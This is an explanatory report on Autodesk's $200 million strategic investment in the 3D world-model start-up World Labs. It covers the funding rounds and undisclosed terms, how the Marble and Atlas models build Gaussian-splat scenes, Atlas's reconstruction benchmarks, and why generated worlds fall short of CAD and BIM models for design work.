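# Autodesk's $200 million investment in World Labs

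## The companies and the terms of the investment

On 18 February 2026 Autodesk, the American company behind AutoCAD and other design software, announced that it had invested $200 million in World Labs, a San Francisco start-up that trains AI models to generate three-dimensional environments. Autodesk became an adviser to World Labs at the same time. The $200 million was part of a $1 billion funding round in which the chip companies AMD and Nvidia also invested. AMD completed its purchase of World Labs on 16 November 2026, EconoTimes reported in *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026).

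Computer-aided design (CAD) means making exact digital models of things to be built or manufactured, such as a hospital or a gearbox. A world model is an AI model that learns how spaces look and change, and can generate, reconstruct or simulate them. World Labs uses the term "spatial intelligence" for the ability to perceive, generate, reason about and act in 3D space. Autodesk prefers the term "physical-world AI", meaning AI that can reason about geometry, materials, physics and time. Autodesk described its deal with World Labs as a strategic investment, which is a minority shareholding that a company buys for technical or commercial benefits as well as a financial return.

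### Autodesk

Autodesk sells software for designing and making things. AutoCAD is its general drafting program. Architects and building engineers use Revit to produce building information models (BIM). These are 3D models whose parts carry data, such as a door's type, size and fire rating. Civil engineers use Civil 3D to lay out roads and land. Manufacturers design parts in Inventor and Fusion, while film studios and game developers use Maya and 3ds Max for characters, effects and animation.

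Autodesk (2026) reported revenue of $7.206 billion for the year to 31 January 2026, up 18 percent from the year before. About 94 percent of it came from subscriptions. Software for architecture, engineering, construction and building operations brought in $3.583 billion, about half of the total. AutoCAD and its cheaper version, AutoCAD LT, brought in $1.787 billion, about a quarter. Manufacturing products brought in $1.379 billion, and media and entertainment products $332 million, or just under 5 percent.

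For Autodesk, $200 million is not a large sum. It is less than 3 percent of a year's revenue and almost exactly one month of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending). In the same year, Autodesk spent $1.643 billion on research and development and $1.4 billion on buying back its own shares. Construction Dive, a trade news site, reported that Autodesk had also announced about 1,000 layoffs on 22 January, some 7 percent of its workforce, mostly in customer-facing sales teams.

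Autodesk's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US listed companies file with the securities regulator, lists Dassault Systèmes, Bentley Systems, Siemens and Adobe among the company's main rivals in design software. Adobe's venture arm had invested in World Labs well before Autodesk did.

### World Labs and its earlier funding

Four researchers in computer vision and graphics founded World Labs in January 2024, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private technology companies. Fei-Fei Li, the chief executive, is a Stanford professor and former chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud. She created ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures used to train a generation of image-recognition systems. Justin Johnson studied under Li and later worked at the University of Michigan and Facebook's AI research group. Ben Mildenhall, formerly of Google Research, co-created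 neural radiance fields, a way of storing a scene in a neural network so that a computer can draw it from new angles. Christoph Lassner had worked at Meta and Epic Games and had built a fast 3D renderer called Pulsar. None of the four was known for work on engineering design software.

In May 2024 Fortune (2024), relaying a Reuters report, wrote that Li was building a start-up with backing from the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Radical Ventures, and that its name, funding and valuation were still secret. The start-up announced itself as World Labs that September, having raised $230 million in funding led by Andreessen Horowitz, Radical Ventures and a third venture firm, NEA. Individual backers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Several technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Adobe and Databricks,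 invested through their venture arms.

At the end of 2025, World Labs had one product, a world generator called Marble. Contrary Research described the company as "pre-revenue" that December, two months before Autodesk's announcement. The research firm expected World Labs to find its first customers among game and virtual-reality developers and visual-effects studios, the market where Autodesk earns the least.

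Sources disagree about World Labs' valuation in 2024. Contrary Research puts it at $200 million in April, rising to more than $1 billion in September with a second round of $130 million. The two rounds totaled $230 million, so the first must have raised about $100 million. Silicon UK's report at the time, *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up*, also gave a valuation of more than $1 billion and noted that World Labs had declined to confirm any figure. AEC Magazine's *Autodesk’s $200m bet on spatial AI* instead says that World Labs raised a $230 million "Series B" in November 2024 at a valuation of about $4 billion.

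The $4 billion figure is almost certainly a mistake. If World Labs had raised $230 million in September and another $230 million in November, its total by the end of that year would have been $460 million. But the total was still $230 million in January 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs reportedly raising funding at $5B valuation* (2026). The same article may be the source of the error. It described a possible new valuation of $5 billion as $4 billion more than in 2024, and a reader could easily mistake the increase for the 2024 valuation. SiliconANGLE's figures imply a 2024 valuation of $1 billion, in line with Contrary Research and Silicon UK.

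It is unclear which round was World Labs' Series B. Start-ups letter their funding rounds in order, and Contrary Research lists the September 2024 funding as an extension of the Series A. But AMD, which had invested before 2026, wrote in *Investing in World Labs* (2026) that it first invested in the Series B. World Labs and its backers may have used different names for the same round. SiliconANGLE lists AMD among the backers who supplied the $230 million, so the label doesn't affect the amount.

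### The February 2026 round

World Labs (2026) announced on 18 February that it had raised "$1 billion in new funding" from investors including AMD, Autodesk, Emerson Collective (Laurene Powell Jobs's investment and philanthropy firm), the fund manager Fidelity, Nvidia, and the Singaporean internet company Sea. *Autodesk makes $200m investment in World Labs* (Architosh, 2026) and *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"* (The Decoder) also list Andreessen Horowitz as a participant. World Labs did not name Andreessen Horowitz in its announcement, but the firm had led the earlier funding, and existing backers usually return.

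The round brought the total raised by World Labs to about $1.23 billion, including an earlier $230 million. Construction Dive, citing World Labs, gave the total as $1 billion, but World Labs' announcement used the word "new" for the $1 billion, which means it doesn't include the earlier money.

Autodesk gave the $200 million figure in the headline of its own announcement, a post by its chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, though The Decoder credits the figure to Bloomberg. Autodesk supplied a fifth of the new money. This does not mean that it owned a fifth of World Labs, because founders, employees and earlier backers already held shares.

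Andy Lopez, a spokesman for the company, called the World Labs deal Autodesk's largest ever investment in a start-up, according to Construction Dive. Autodesk's accounts are consistent with that, at least for recent years. In January 2025 its direct investments in private companies had a total book value of $168 million, less than the single payment to World Labs. Autodesk spent $27 million on strategic investments in the year to January 2024, $22 million in the following year and $216 million in the year to January 2026.

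That jump also suggests when Autodesk paid. Autodesk announced the deal in February, after its financial year had closed, but its later accounts show too little spending on strategic investments to include the $200 million. Autodesk's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for February to April reports purchases of only $5 million, and Autodesk's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the period to the end of July reports only $10 million over six months. The $200 million is therefore very probably part of the $216 million, which would mean that Autodesk had paid by 31 January, at least eighteen days before it announced the deal. This is an inference, because Autodesk gives only totals in these lines and does not name the companies.

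This inference is slightly odd, though, because the round was apparently still open on 22 January. That evening Bloomberg reported that World Labs was in talks to raise up to $500 million at a $5 billion valuation, and its sources cautioned that the terms could still change. Either Autodesk's part closed within nine days of that report, or Autodesk had paid before some other investors.

The $5 billion valuation often cited for the February round comes from those talks. The Decoder pointed out that World Labs did not disclose the final valuation. The round was twice as large as the one Bloomberg had described, so the valuation may have changed too.

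| Date | Event | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | First round | About $100 million | $200 million (Contrary Research) |
| September 2024 | Second round | $130 million | More than $1 billion (Contrary Research, Silicon UK) |
| January 2026 | Reported talks | Up to $500 million | $5 billion (SiliconANGLE, citing Bloomberg) |
| February 2026 | Completed round | $1 billion | Undisclosed |

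### What Autodesk received

Anagnost's post is the most detailed public account of the terms, but it discloses few of them. He wrote that the relationship would let Autodesk "serve as an advisor to World Labs" and work closely with it "at the research and model level". He said the focus was on "exchanging ideas, shaping direction, and strengthening Autodesk's long-term AI foundation". World Labs' funding notice listed Autodesk as an investor and did not mention an advisory role.

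As Anagnost described the arrangement, Autodesk, a customer-facing software company with four decades of experience in geometry and simulation, would advise World Labs, a research company, on what designers need. The two would collaborate on research and models, at a stage before there is a product to sell. Anagnost promised no feature, named no Autodesk program that would change, and gave no dates. On an earnings call eight days later, in Autodesk's *Q426 Opening Commentary*, he cited the investment as an example of the "ecosystem of partners" that Autodesk was building around its own technology.

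Autodesk's arrangement with World Labs is easiest to understand when compared with the other ways a company can gain access to another company's technology.

Autodesk could have licensed World Labs' models and built them into Maya or Revit without owning any shares. A licence is a contract that lets one company use specified technology belonging to another on set terms, often for a royalty. Autodesk holds such licences and expects to sign more, according to its Form 10-K. A shareholding gives the holder part of a company's value, but no right to use what the company makes unless a separate agreement grants one.

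A joint venture would have tied Autodesk and World Labs together more closely. In a joint venture, the partners set up a new business that they own in common, and each contributes money, equipment or skills. They share its output and its losses, and they have to agree on how to run it. AMD (2025) announced plans for one with the network-equipment maker Cisco and the Saudi AI company HUMAIN, to install up to a gigawatt of AI computing capacity by 2030, beginning with 100 megawatts. Autodesk and World Labs announced no common business, and each kept its own models, staff and management.

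In a takeover, the buyer gets control of the whole company and can decide what its researchers work on, whereas an adviser can only make recommendations that the company is free to ignore. Autodesk has often bought companies, and spent $825 million on acquisitions in the year to January 2025, though it made none the following year. AMD took over World Labs, and *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the price as $8.2 billion. After the deal closed, Li became AMD's chief scientist, reporting to its chief executive, according to *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (Evertiq, 2026).

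Autodesk's deal was looser than any of these. It got a financial claim on World Labs' future and an advisory role that let it talk to the company's researchers. That role may be valuable if the researchers want to hear what Autodesk has to tell them, and the founders' background suggests they had things to learn about engineering. But its value depended on goodwill, unlike that of a licence.

The shares also carried financial risks. Shares in a private company have no market price, and Autodesk notes in its Form 10-K that its holdings of this kind generally come with restrictions on sale or transfer. By January 2026, Autodesk had recorded a cumulative $140 million of reductions in the value of its earlier private investments, against $29 million of increases.

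### What the companies did not disclose

Autodesk did not say what percentage of World Labs it bought or what kind of security it holds. Investors in a funding round like this one normally receive preferred shares, but Autodesk's accounts use "strategic investments" for debt as well as shares. The valuation is also undisclosed, but the figure reported from talks was $5 billion. If that included the new money, $200 million would have bought 4 percent of the company. If it was the value before a $1 billion round, the stake would have been about 3.3 percent. A higher final valuation would make the stake smaller. These estimates rely on reported talks, so the true percentage could be some way outside this range.

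Between February and April 2026, Autodesk raised the book value of its private shareholdings by $60 million. Under its accounting method, Autodesk raises the value of a holding when the company it has invested in sells the same or similar shares at a higher price. Some or all of the $60 million might relate to World Labs, but Autodesk published only the total for the whole portfolio.

Some of this lack of disclosure is ordinary. Private companies in the United States do not have to publish accounts as listed companies do, and Autodesk says in its Form 10-K that even its own assessments of such investments rely on information it has to request from the companies.

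The rights attached to the shares matter more for judging what the deal could achieve, but there is little public information about them either. Neither company mentioned a seat on World Labs' board. A director, unlike an adviser, votes on budgets, senior appointments and the sale of the company. With a holding of a few percent, Autodesk would have had little formal say in these decisions unless its contract provided for it. AEC Magazine, which covers technology for architects and engineers, described Autodesk as "one voice among several large, technically sophisticated stakeholders".

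Neither company mentioned exclusivity either, meaning a promise by World Labs not to work in the same way with Autodesk's competitors. The available evidence suggests that World Labs made no broad promise of this kind. Adobe's venture arm was already a shareholder. A month after Autodesk's announcement, AMD wrote about its own investment and described "continued technical and go-to-market collaborations" with World Labs, including work to run the start-up's models efficiently on AMD's processors. That joint engineering is more concrete than any Anagnost described. World Labs could still have made a narrower promise covering only CAD or construction software, but there is no public sign of one.

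Autodesk did not say whether it had a licence to use World Labs' models in its own products, whether it would get new models before other customers, or who would own inventions from the joint research.

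## How World Labs' models produce a 3D world

After Autodesk invested, World Labs followed its world generator, Marble, with a model called Atlas. It introduced Atlas on 1 September 2026 and opened it to the public on 12 November. Both models turn text or pictures into a scene that a user can look around in, and both can output the scene as a cloud of Gaussian splats, which are soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs in 3D space.

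### Renderers, simulators and planners

AI researchers use "world model" for several different things. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts these models by what they output. It starts from a loop that textbooks on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) have used for decades. An agent, such as a person or a robot, takes an action. The action changes the state of the world, meaning the full set of facts about every object, including its position and speed. The agent never sees the state directly, so it chooses its next action using only observations, such as a camera image.

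A renderer outputs observations as pictures for people to look at, a simulator outputs the state of the world as data that programs can calculate with, and a planner outputs actions. If there is a cup on a table, a renderer draws it from a new angle, a simulator works out what happens when something pushes it, and a planner tells a robot's hand how to pick it up. World Labs uses this example to argue that all three tasks rely on the same underlying knowledge, so one model should in principle be able to do them all.

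For Autodesk, the difference between renderers and simulators matters most. World Labs lists architects and designers among the people who need a simulator, because they need accuracy as well as visual quality. It writes that renderers' outputs "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". A generated drone shot of a city may look flawless from above, but the buildings fall apart when a viewer tries to drive through the streets.

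World Labs classifies its RTFM model, announced in October 2025, as a renderer. According to Rubloff in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, RTFM generated each frame directly from earlier frames and had no explicit geometry.

Marble is harder to classify. It exports geometry that other programs can use, which a pure renderer does not do. But World Labs staff, answering questions about Atlas on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, defined a simulator as a model that predicts how the world responds to actions. Marble does not do this, so it is not a simulator by their definition. The staff put Atlas "somewhere between renderer and simulator" because it draws views of a consistent 3D world and can also output explicit 3D for use in a simulation. They said Atlas is not a planner because it does not predict actions for a robot.

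### Marble

World Labs previewed Marble in September 2025 and released it to everyone on 12 November. The simplest way to use it is to type a sentence or upload one picture. One of the company's sample prompts describes a hobbit's kitchen with woven baskets and copper kettles in pale blue daylight, and Marble generates a kitchen that the user can move around in. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) acknowledges that the model has to make up every detail the prompt leaves out.

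Users who want more control can give Marble separate pictures for different parts of the world, such as the front and back of a room, and it generates the transitions between them. They can also supply a video or a rough 3D layout.

With World Labs' Chisel tool, a user draws walls in a 3D editor or uploads an existing GLB or FBX model, then types a description of how the place should look, according to the company's guide, *Chisel scene*. The geometry sets where things are and the text sets what they look like, so the same four walls can become a hospital ward or a castle kitchen. This is closer to how architects work than typing a description alone, since they usually settle a room's arrangement before its finishes.

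Once Marble has generated a world, the user can edit it, extend it or join it to other worlds. *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that models that generate 3D spaces typically do so as the user moves and don't keep a lasting world. Marble's worlds persist, so a user can save one and open it in another program.

For that last step the user has to export the world, as splats, as a mesh or as a video. A mesh is a surface made of connected flat polygons, usually triangles, and most 3D software works with meshes. World Labs gives these sizes for its main exports:

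| Export | Approximate size | Purpose or content |
|---|---|---|
| Full splats | 2 million splats | Most detailed splat version |
| Low-resolution splats | 500,000 splats | Lighter version of the same scene |
| Collider mesh | 100,000–200,000 triangles | Simple physics, such as stopping a character at a wall |
| Textured mesh | 600,000 triangles | Surfaces with images wrapped around them |
| Vertex-coloured mesh | 1 million triangles | Surfaces with a colour at each corner |

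The meshes are the weaker product. A high-quality one takes up to an hour to generate, and World Labs recommends in its help pages exporting splats instead for the cleanest image. The two high-quality meshes can show visual faults in different places, so the company suggests comparing them. World Labs' *Exporting from Marble* states that the free plan allows no exports, the paid Standard plan covers splats, panoramas and collider meshes, and the high-quality textured mesh and commercial rights require the Pro plan.

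Size is also hard to determine, because a photograph alone doesn't show whether a room is three metres wide or thirty. A later update made exported worlds "roughly scaled" to real-world units by default, according to *World Labs Releases Marble Update* on the trade site Radiancefields.com. This saves work for someone placing a scene in a game or a robot simulator, but an architect would still have to measure the real room.

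On 21 January 2026, four weeks before the Autodesk announcement, World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) introduced an application programming interface (API) that lets other programs send requests to Marble. A developer's program sends text, images, a 360-degree panorama or a video, and can do other work until the finished world is ready to collect. Each world captures layout, depth, lighting and spatial structure.

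World Labs highlighted architecture at the launch, along with games and robotics. Fenestra, a web-based workspace for architects, used the interface to turn sketches into places that designers and clients could walk through together. The firm SHoP Architects said the technology would make it easier to communicate with clients. These uses come at the start of a project, when people are still deciding what they want. Any developer, including Autodesk, could use the interface.

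### Gaussian splats

Each splat has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour. The shape is an ellipsoid that can be round like a ball, flat like a coin or long and thin like a needle, and it can point in any direction. Position takes three numbers, size three, direction four, opacity one and a plain colour three, for a total of fourteen. At that rate, a Marble world of 2 million splats contains about 28 million numbers.

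The edges are soft. A splat is densest at its centre and fades outwards along a bell curve, the Gaussian curve that gives it its name. If *o* is the opacity at the centre, the opacity *a* at some other point in the image is

*a* = *o* × exp(−*d*²/2)

where *d* is the distance from the centre, counted in widths of the splat in that direction. One width out, the splat has about 61 percent of its central opacity, and two widths out about 14 percent.

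To draw an image, the computer works out which splats lie along the line of sight through each pixel and sorts them from front to back. It then blends their colours with this rule:

C = Σ cᵢ aᵢ Π (1 − aⱼ)

C is the final colour of the pixel, cᵢ is the colour of splat *i*, and aᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. The product covers every splat *j* in front of splat *i*. Each factor (1 − aⱼ) is the fraction of light that gets through splat *j*.

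Suppose a red splat with an opacity of 0.6 sits in front of a blue splat with an opacity of 0.5, and the background is white. The red splat contributes 0.6 of the pixel and lets through 0.4 of the light from behind. The blue splat contributes half of that, or 0.2, and the background contributes the remaining 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel's red, green and blue values are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, which make a strong pink. If the blue splat were in front, it would contribute 0.5 and the red one 0.3, and the pixel would look violet. Because the order affects the color, the computer has to sort the splats again as the viewer moves.

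Bernhard Kerbl, Georgios Kopanas and colleagues introduced this way of storing scenes in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023). The leading method before it was Mildenhall's neural radiance field. Its pictures were beautiful but slow to produce, because the original version ran a neural network at many points along each pixel's line of sight. Sorting and blending blobs takes much less computation, so Kerbl and colleagues could draw detailed scenes at more than 30 frames a second.

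Each scene came from many photographs of one real place. The computer began with a sparse set of 3D points, put a splat at each one, drew the scene from the position of a real camera and compared the result with the real photograph. Then it slightly adjusted the splats' properties, including their opacity and colour, to reduce the difference. It repeated this thousands of times, adding splats where detail was missing and deleting ones that had become almost invisible. The blending rule suits this procedure because a small change in any splat's opacity or colour causes a small, calculable change in the pixel.

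That procedure needs photographs from all around the scene. With only one photograph, many arrangements of splats would reproduce the picture perfectly but look wrong from the side. World Labs' models use what they have learned from other scenes to infer what the photograph doesn't show.

Splats also lack the exact faces and edges of a CAD model, which limits their use in design work. A generated wall is a dense layer of blobs that looks flat from a normal distance, and nothing marks where the wall ends and the floor begins.

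### Atlas

World Labs trained Atlas from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". "Multimodal" means it handles several kinds of data, in this case text, images, camera poses and depth maps. It treats a video as a series of images. A camera pose records where a camera is and which way it points. A depth map is an image in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour.

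An autoregressive model produces a sequence one element at a time, basing each new element on the earlier ones. Chatbots write this way, adding one word fragment after another. In Atlas, an element can be an entire image or depth map. If a user supplies three photographs and asks for two new views, Atlas generates the fourth image from the first three, then the fifth from the first four. Basing the fifth image on the fourth as well as the photographs helps keep the new views consistent with each other.

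Diffusion is the method that Atlas uses to make each element. During training, a diffusion model sees images mixed with random noise and learns how to remove the noise. Atlas uses a variety known as rectified flow, which mixes the two along a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − *t*) × image + *t* × noise

At *t* = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. The network learns to estimate the direction from image to noise, which is noise minus image. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in the image and 0.2 in the noise. At *t* = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the direction is −0.6. Subtracting half of −0.6 from 0.5 gives the original 0.8. To generate a new image, Atlas starts from noise, estimates the direction, takes a small step back, and repeats until a clean image is left. More steps take longer and generally give a better picture. Atlas performs these steps on a compressed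 version of the image to save computing power.

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most chatbots. As it builds each element, it can draw on the relevant parts of the earlier sequence. World Labs chose the transformer partly because engineers have found many ways to run it quickly on modern chips.

Most of this is familiar from other image and video models, but World Labs added a camera pose to every image and depth map, so the sequence also records where each picture belongs in space. World Labs calls this "spatial context". A user can place photographs of two unrelated rooms at different positions, and Atlas will generate a doorway or hallway to connect them. According to the company's staff on Hacker News, photographs of a real place don't need to come with poses if they overlap enough for software to calculate the poses.

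Depth maps let Atlas turn images into 3D. A pixel gives only a direction from the camera, but a direction and a distance give a point in space. In a simple camera model, a point's sideways position is its pixel's offset from the centre of the image, multiplied by the point's depth and divided by the camera's focal length. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 500 pixels right of centre and 4 metres deep is 2 metres to the right. Doing this for every pixel of every view produces a cloud of points. Rubloff, who founded and edits Radiancefields.com, explains that Atlas then fills the remaining gaps in the cloud to make a complete splat scene, the same form that Marble uses. Given only one image, Atlas generates the missing views and estimates their depth at the same time.

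Atlas can also output images directly, without making splats, including up to a minute of video at 1440p resolution (1,440 rows of pixels). It follows the camera path the user draws. On 5 November 2026 World Labs showed Frameboy, a real-time version of Atlas for exploring worlds interactively.

The public release a week later included several tools. Viewfinder builds a scene from photographs and lets the user plan camera movements through it. It accepts up to 64 inputs, according to *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (Zhang, 2026), a hands-on review for the Chinese technology site ifanr. World Labs says the model can use more than a hundred, so the 64-input limit seems to come from the tool. Relight changes the lighting of a splat scene, and Splats to Mesh converts a splat scene into a textured mesh for game engines.

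The release also included a new version of Chisel, which now does much of the layout itself. Users can give it a picture, document, web page or 3D model, and an AI agent builds a plain, uncoloured version of the scene. When Zhang uploaded a childlike sketch of houses and a winding path, the agent assembled the buildings, cut doors and windows, and positioned cameras. It also checked for floating or intersecting objects and corrected them. Atlas then supplied the appearance, with a choice of weather and time of day.

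The agent runs on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the price list that Zhang saw. So Chisel relies on another company's model to decide what goes where, which is the part of the process closest to design. Autodesk has its own research in that area, and it may have less to learn from World Labs there than about appearance and reconstruction.

In November, a complete splat scene cost 5,000 credits, and new users received 10,000 free credits. In *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation*, Foroudian (2026) mentions a price of about $5 per scene but could not confirm it with World Labs. Foroudian recommends Atlas for early-stage work rather than final deliverables until its costs and mesh quality are clearer.

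### How well Atlas reconstructs real places

World Labs published two comparisons with rival models. It ran both itself, although outside raters judged one. As Rubloff noted, the September announcement came without a paper, a model card (a standard description of a model and its limits) or code, so outsiders had little to check the results against.

The reconstruction test is more relevant to Autodesk. Each model received a few photographs of a real or simulated place, along with the camera poses, and had to predict the 3D point behind every pixel. The score is the relative error, meaning how far the predicted point is from the true one as a share of the true distance. World Labs compared Atlas with five recent open-source models built specifically for reconstruction, and re-ran all five to test every model under the same conditions. The table gives errors in thousandths, so 10 means 1 percent,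 and lower is better.

| Dataset | Scenes | Atlas | Best of five rivals | Worst of five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | Small objects | 8.6 | 9.7 | 18.2 |
| ETH3D | Buildings and outdoor areas | 9.3 | 11.4 | 34.8 |
| KITTI | Streets, filmed from a car | 60.0 | 60.2 | 115.3 |
| NRGBD | Computer-made rooms | 6.5 | 10.5 | 20.2 |
| 7-Scenes | Small indoor spaces | 37.8 | 39.3 | 50.8 |
| Tanks and Temples | Large objects and buildings | 42.4 | 40.2 | 60.8 |
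| ScanNet | Scanned rooms | 12.4 | 15.7 | 37.0 |
| Average | All seven datasets | 25.3 | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Atlas had the lowest average error, about 12 percent below the strongest competitor's. It did especially well on computer-generated rooms. On KITTI it nearly tied with the best competitor, and on Tanks and Temples another model beat it. The result is still impressive for a general model, because the competing models only do reconstruction.

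It is also far below the accuracy of a building survey. An average error of 2.5 percent puts a wall 4 metres from the camera about 10 centimetres out of place. On the KITTI streets, the 6 percent error is more than a metre at 20 metres. The test also gave the models the camera poses. Someone working from ordinary phone snapshots would have to estimate the poses first, and any mistake would add to the error.

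In the other comparison, each model made a video from one picture and a camera movement, and outside raters chose the video that followed the movement better. They preferred Atlas 75 percent of the time against MiniMax H3, 81 percent against Gemini Omni Flash, 86 percent against Happy Horse 1.1, 93 percent against FLUX 3 and 94 percent against Seedance 2.5. Atlas's lead grew as the movements became more complicated.

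These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because Atlas received the exact camera path as numbers, while the other models, which don't accept camera paths, received a description in words. World Labs disclosed this and acknowledged that better prompts might have helped some of the rivals. The test shows the benefit of giving a model precise camera positions, but not that Atlas makes better videos in general, because the raters judged only camera movement.

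### Movement, physics and hidden areas

Marble's exported splat scenes are static. A user can walk through a generated kitchen but can't boil the kettle or open the cupboard doors.

Atlas can take video of a moving subject and show it from a new angle. World Labs' examples used footage from three to five phones on tripods. One commenter on Hacker News noticed that time in these demonstrations seemed to freeze whenever the camera moved, and suspected that the model had trouble keeping a changing scene consistent. World Labs staff replied that Atlas can handle some motion, pointing to cars driving through a city made of candy and gentle waves in another video, and said they planned to improve this.

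Neither model calculates forces. A generated car moves the way cars tend to move in videos, and Atlas can draw that without data on the car's weight. Robotics researchers who want real physics load a generated world into a separate simulator, such as Nvidia's Isaac Sim. World Labs says only that Atlas "aids in building" simulations in which a robot handles rigid, jointed or soft objects. Atlas processes only text, images, camera poses and depth maps, and apart from text, none of these records what a beam is made of or how much load it can carry. An engineer would need to get that information elsewhere.

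Atlas fills in whatever the photographs don't show with something plausible, which may be the most serious problem for anyone who wants to use these models on real buildings. In one of World Labs' demonstrations, the model generated an aerial view from a single ground-level photograph of a garden. The garden was accurate, but everything around it was invented. With a second photograph, of a cottage beside the garden, the cottage was accurate too, but the main house was still invented. The whole scene matched the real place only after the model received a third photograph.

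World Labs sums this up as "the more it sees, the less it imagines". The invented parts are much of the appeal for a film-maker, but they could be expensive in a renovation, because a made-up wall may look just as convincing as a real one to someone who has never visited the building.

World Labs staff said on Hacker News that Atlas can avoid this by running in a mode that estimates depth only for the pixels in the input photographs and generates nothing for areas the cameras didn't capture. The result has holes, so a surveyor can see where to take more photographs.

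## How a CAD model differs from a generated world

Even if Atlas had photographs of every corner of a building and invented nothing, its output would be very different from an architect's model of the same building. A splat scene records how a place looks, while a CAD model records exact sizes, and some also record what each part is and how the parts depend on each other.

### What the different models store

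Most of the differences appear in a simple metal part, such as a steel plate 100 mm long, 60 mm wide and 10 mm thick, with a 10 mm hole through the middle.

A mesh stores the plate as a list of points and a list of the triangles that connect them. Without the hole, 8 points and 12 triangles would describe the plate exactly. The hole is harder, because triangles are flat and the hole is round. Suppose the mesh approximates the hole with 32 flat strips whose corners lie on the true circle. The distance between opposite strips is then

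10 mm × cos(180°/32) ≈ 9.95 mm

A common fit for a shaft in a 10 mm hole allows the hole's diameter to vary by only 0.015 mm, and the mesh's error is about three times that. More triangles would reduce the error but never remove it.

A program can still calculate the plate's volume from the mesh. It connects each triangle to a fixed point to make a thin pyramid, then adds up the pyramids' volumes, counting some as negative depending on which way the triangle faces. If **a**, **b** and **c** are the corners of a triangle, the sum is

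V = ⅙ Σ **a** · (**b** × **c**)

The formula gives about 59,220 mm³ for this mesh, and the true volume is 59,215 mm³. So the mesh is good enough to estimate the plate's weight, but not to check whether a shaft will fit. The formula also needs a closed surface, and meshes made from scans often have gaps.

A boundary representation (B-rep) describes the plate by its exact faces, edges and corners. The plate has seven faces, six flat and one cylindrical. The program stores the cylindrical face as a true cylinder with a radius of 5 mm, so it can report the hole's diameter as exactly 10 mm. The volume is 100 × 60 × 10 − π × 5² × 10, or 59,214.6 mm³. The shape doesn't include a material, but CAD programs let the user assign one. With ordinary steel, the plate weighs about 465 grams.

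A parametric model stores the steps for making the plate: draw a rectangle 100 mm by 60 mm, give it a thickness of 10 mm, and cut a 10 mm hole halfway along and halfway across. The program follows these steps to produce the B-rep. If the designer changes the length to 120 mm, the program runs the steps again and the hole moves to the new middle. With only a B-rep, the designer could pull one end of the plate outwards by 20 mm, but the hole would stay where it was. Engineers use the term "design intent" for the reasons and rules behind a shape, such as keeping the hole in the middle. In *The next stage in 3D design is here*, Mike Haley, who leads Autodesk's research group, says parametric CAD is appealing because it gives designers control, so a designer who types "2.5 inches" gets exactly 2.5 inches.

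A BIM adds data about what each part is, such as a door's fire rating, and how the parts are connected, such as which wall the door sits in and which rooms it joins. *Autodesk’s journey to AI* gives the example of a wall that belongs to a room on a certain level, forms part of a fire compartment and affects the project's costs. With this data, someone can count the fire doors on the second floor, which they couldn't do from geometry alone.

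| Model | What it stores | Exact distances? | Volume? | Material? | Which part is a door? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian splats | Soft coloured blobs | No | No | No, only appearance | No |
| Mesh | Points and flat polygons | Only where the real surface is flat | Yes, if the mesh is closed | Usually only appearance | Only if someone labels it |
| B-rep | Exact faces, edges and corners | Yes | Yes | If the user attaches one | Only if someone labels it |
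| Parametric model | Dimensions, rules and steps | Yes, and the user can change them | Yes | If the user attaches one | Only if someone labels it |
| BIM | Building parts, their data and their connections | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone enters it | Yes |

The categories overlap; a Revit model, for instance, is both parametric and a BIM. "Exact" refers only to the model, so if a surveyor measured a wall wrongly, a BIM based on that measurement will have the wrong length, even if that length is specified to the nearest millimetre.

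### Widening a doorway

Suppose an architect has to widen a doorway from 800 mm to 900 mm. In Revit, the architect selects the door and changes it to a 900 mm type. Revit normally stores the width with the door type, so editing the type's width instead would widen every door of that type in the building.

The opening in the wall grows with the door, because the door object cuts the opening. If the wall is 4 metres long and 2.5 metres high and the door is 2.1 metres high, the area to plaster on each side falls from 8.32 to 8.11 square metres. The door schedule, a table of every door in the building, now gives the width as 900 mm. The plans and elevations change too, because Revit draws them from the same model. Autodesk advertises that Civil 3D also updates documentation automatically when the design changes.

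A wider opening may need a stronger beam above it, and the new frame may collide with a light switch. Revit won't necessarily catch either problem, so the architect still has work to do, but an engineer can use the model's dimensions to check for both.

In a generated splat scene, no part is marked as a door, so the user has to select the right blobs by hand. The soft blobs at the edge of the frame may also cover some of the wall. Stretching the selection by 12.5 percent would widen the door from 800 mm to 900 mm, but it would also stretch a 140 mm handle to almost 158 mm. The user would then have to delete a strip of wall to make room. The scene has no schedule or drawings to update.

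It is also hard to know whether the doorway was 800 mm wide to begin with. Atlas's average error is about 10 centimetres at a distance of 4 metres, which is as large as the change. The error in the doorway's width may be smaller, because both sides of the frame are likely to be off in the same direction, but no dimension is guaranteed to be accurate.

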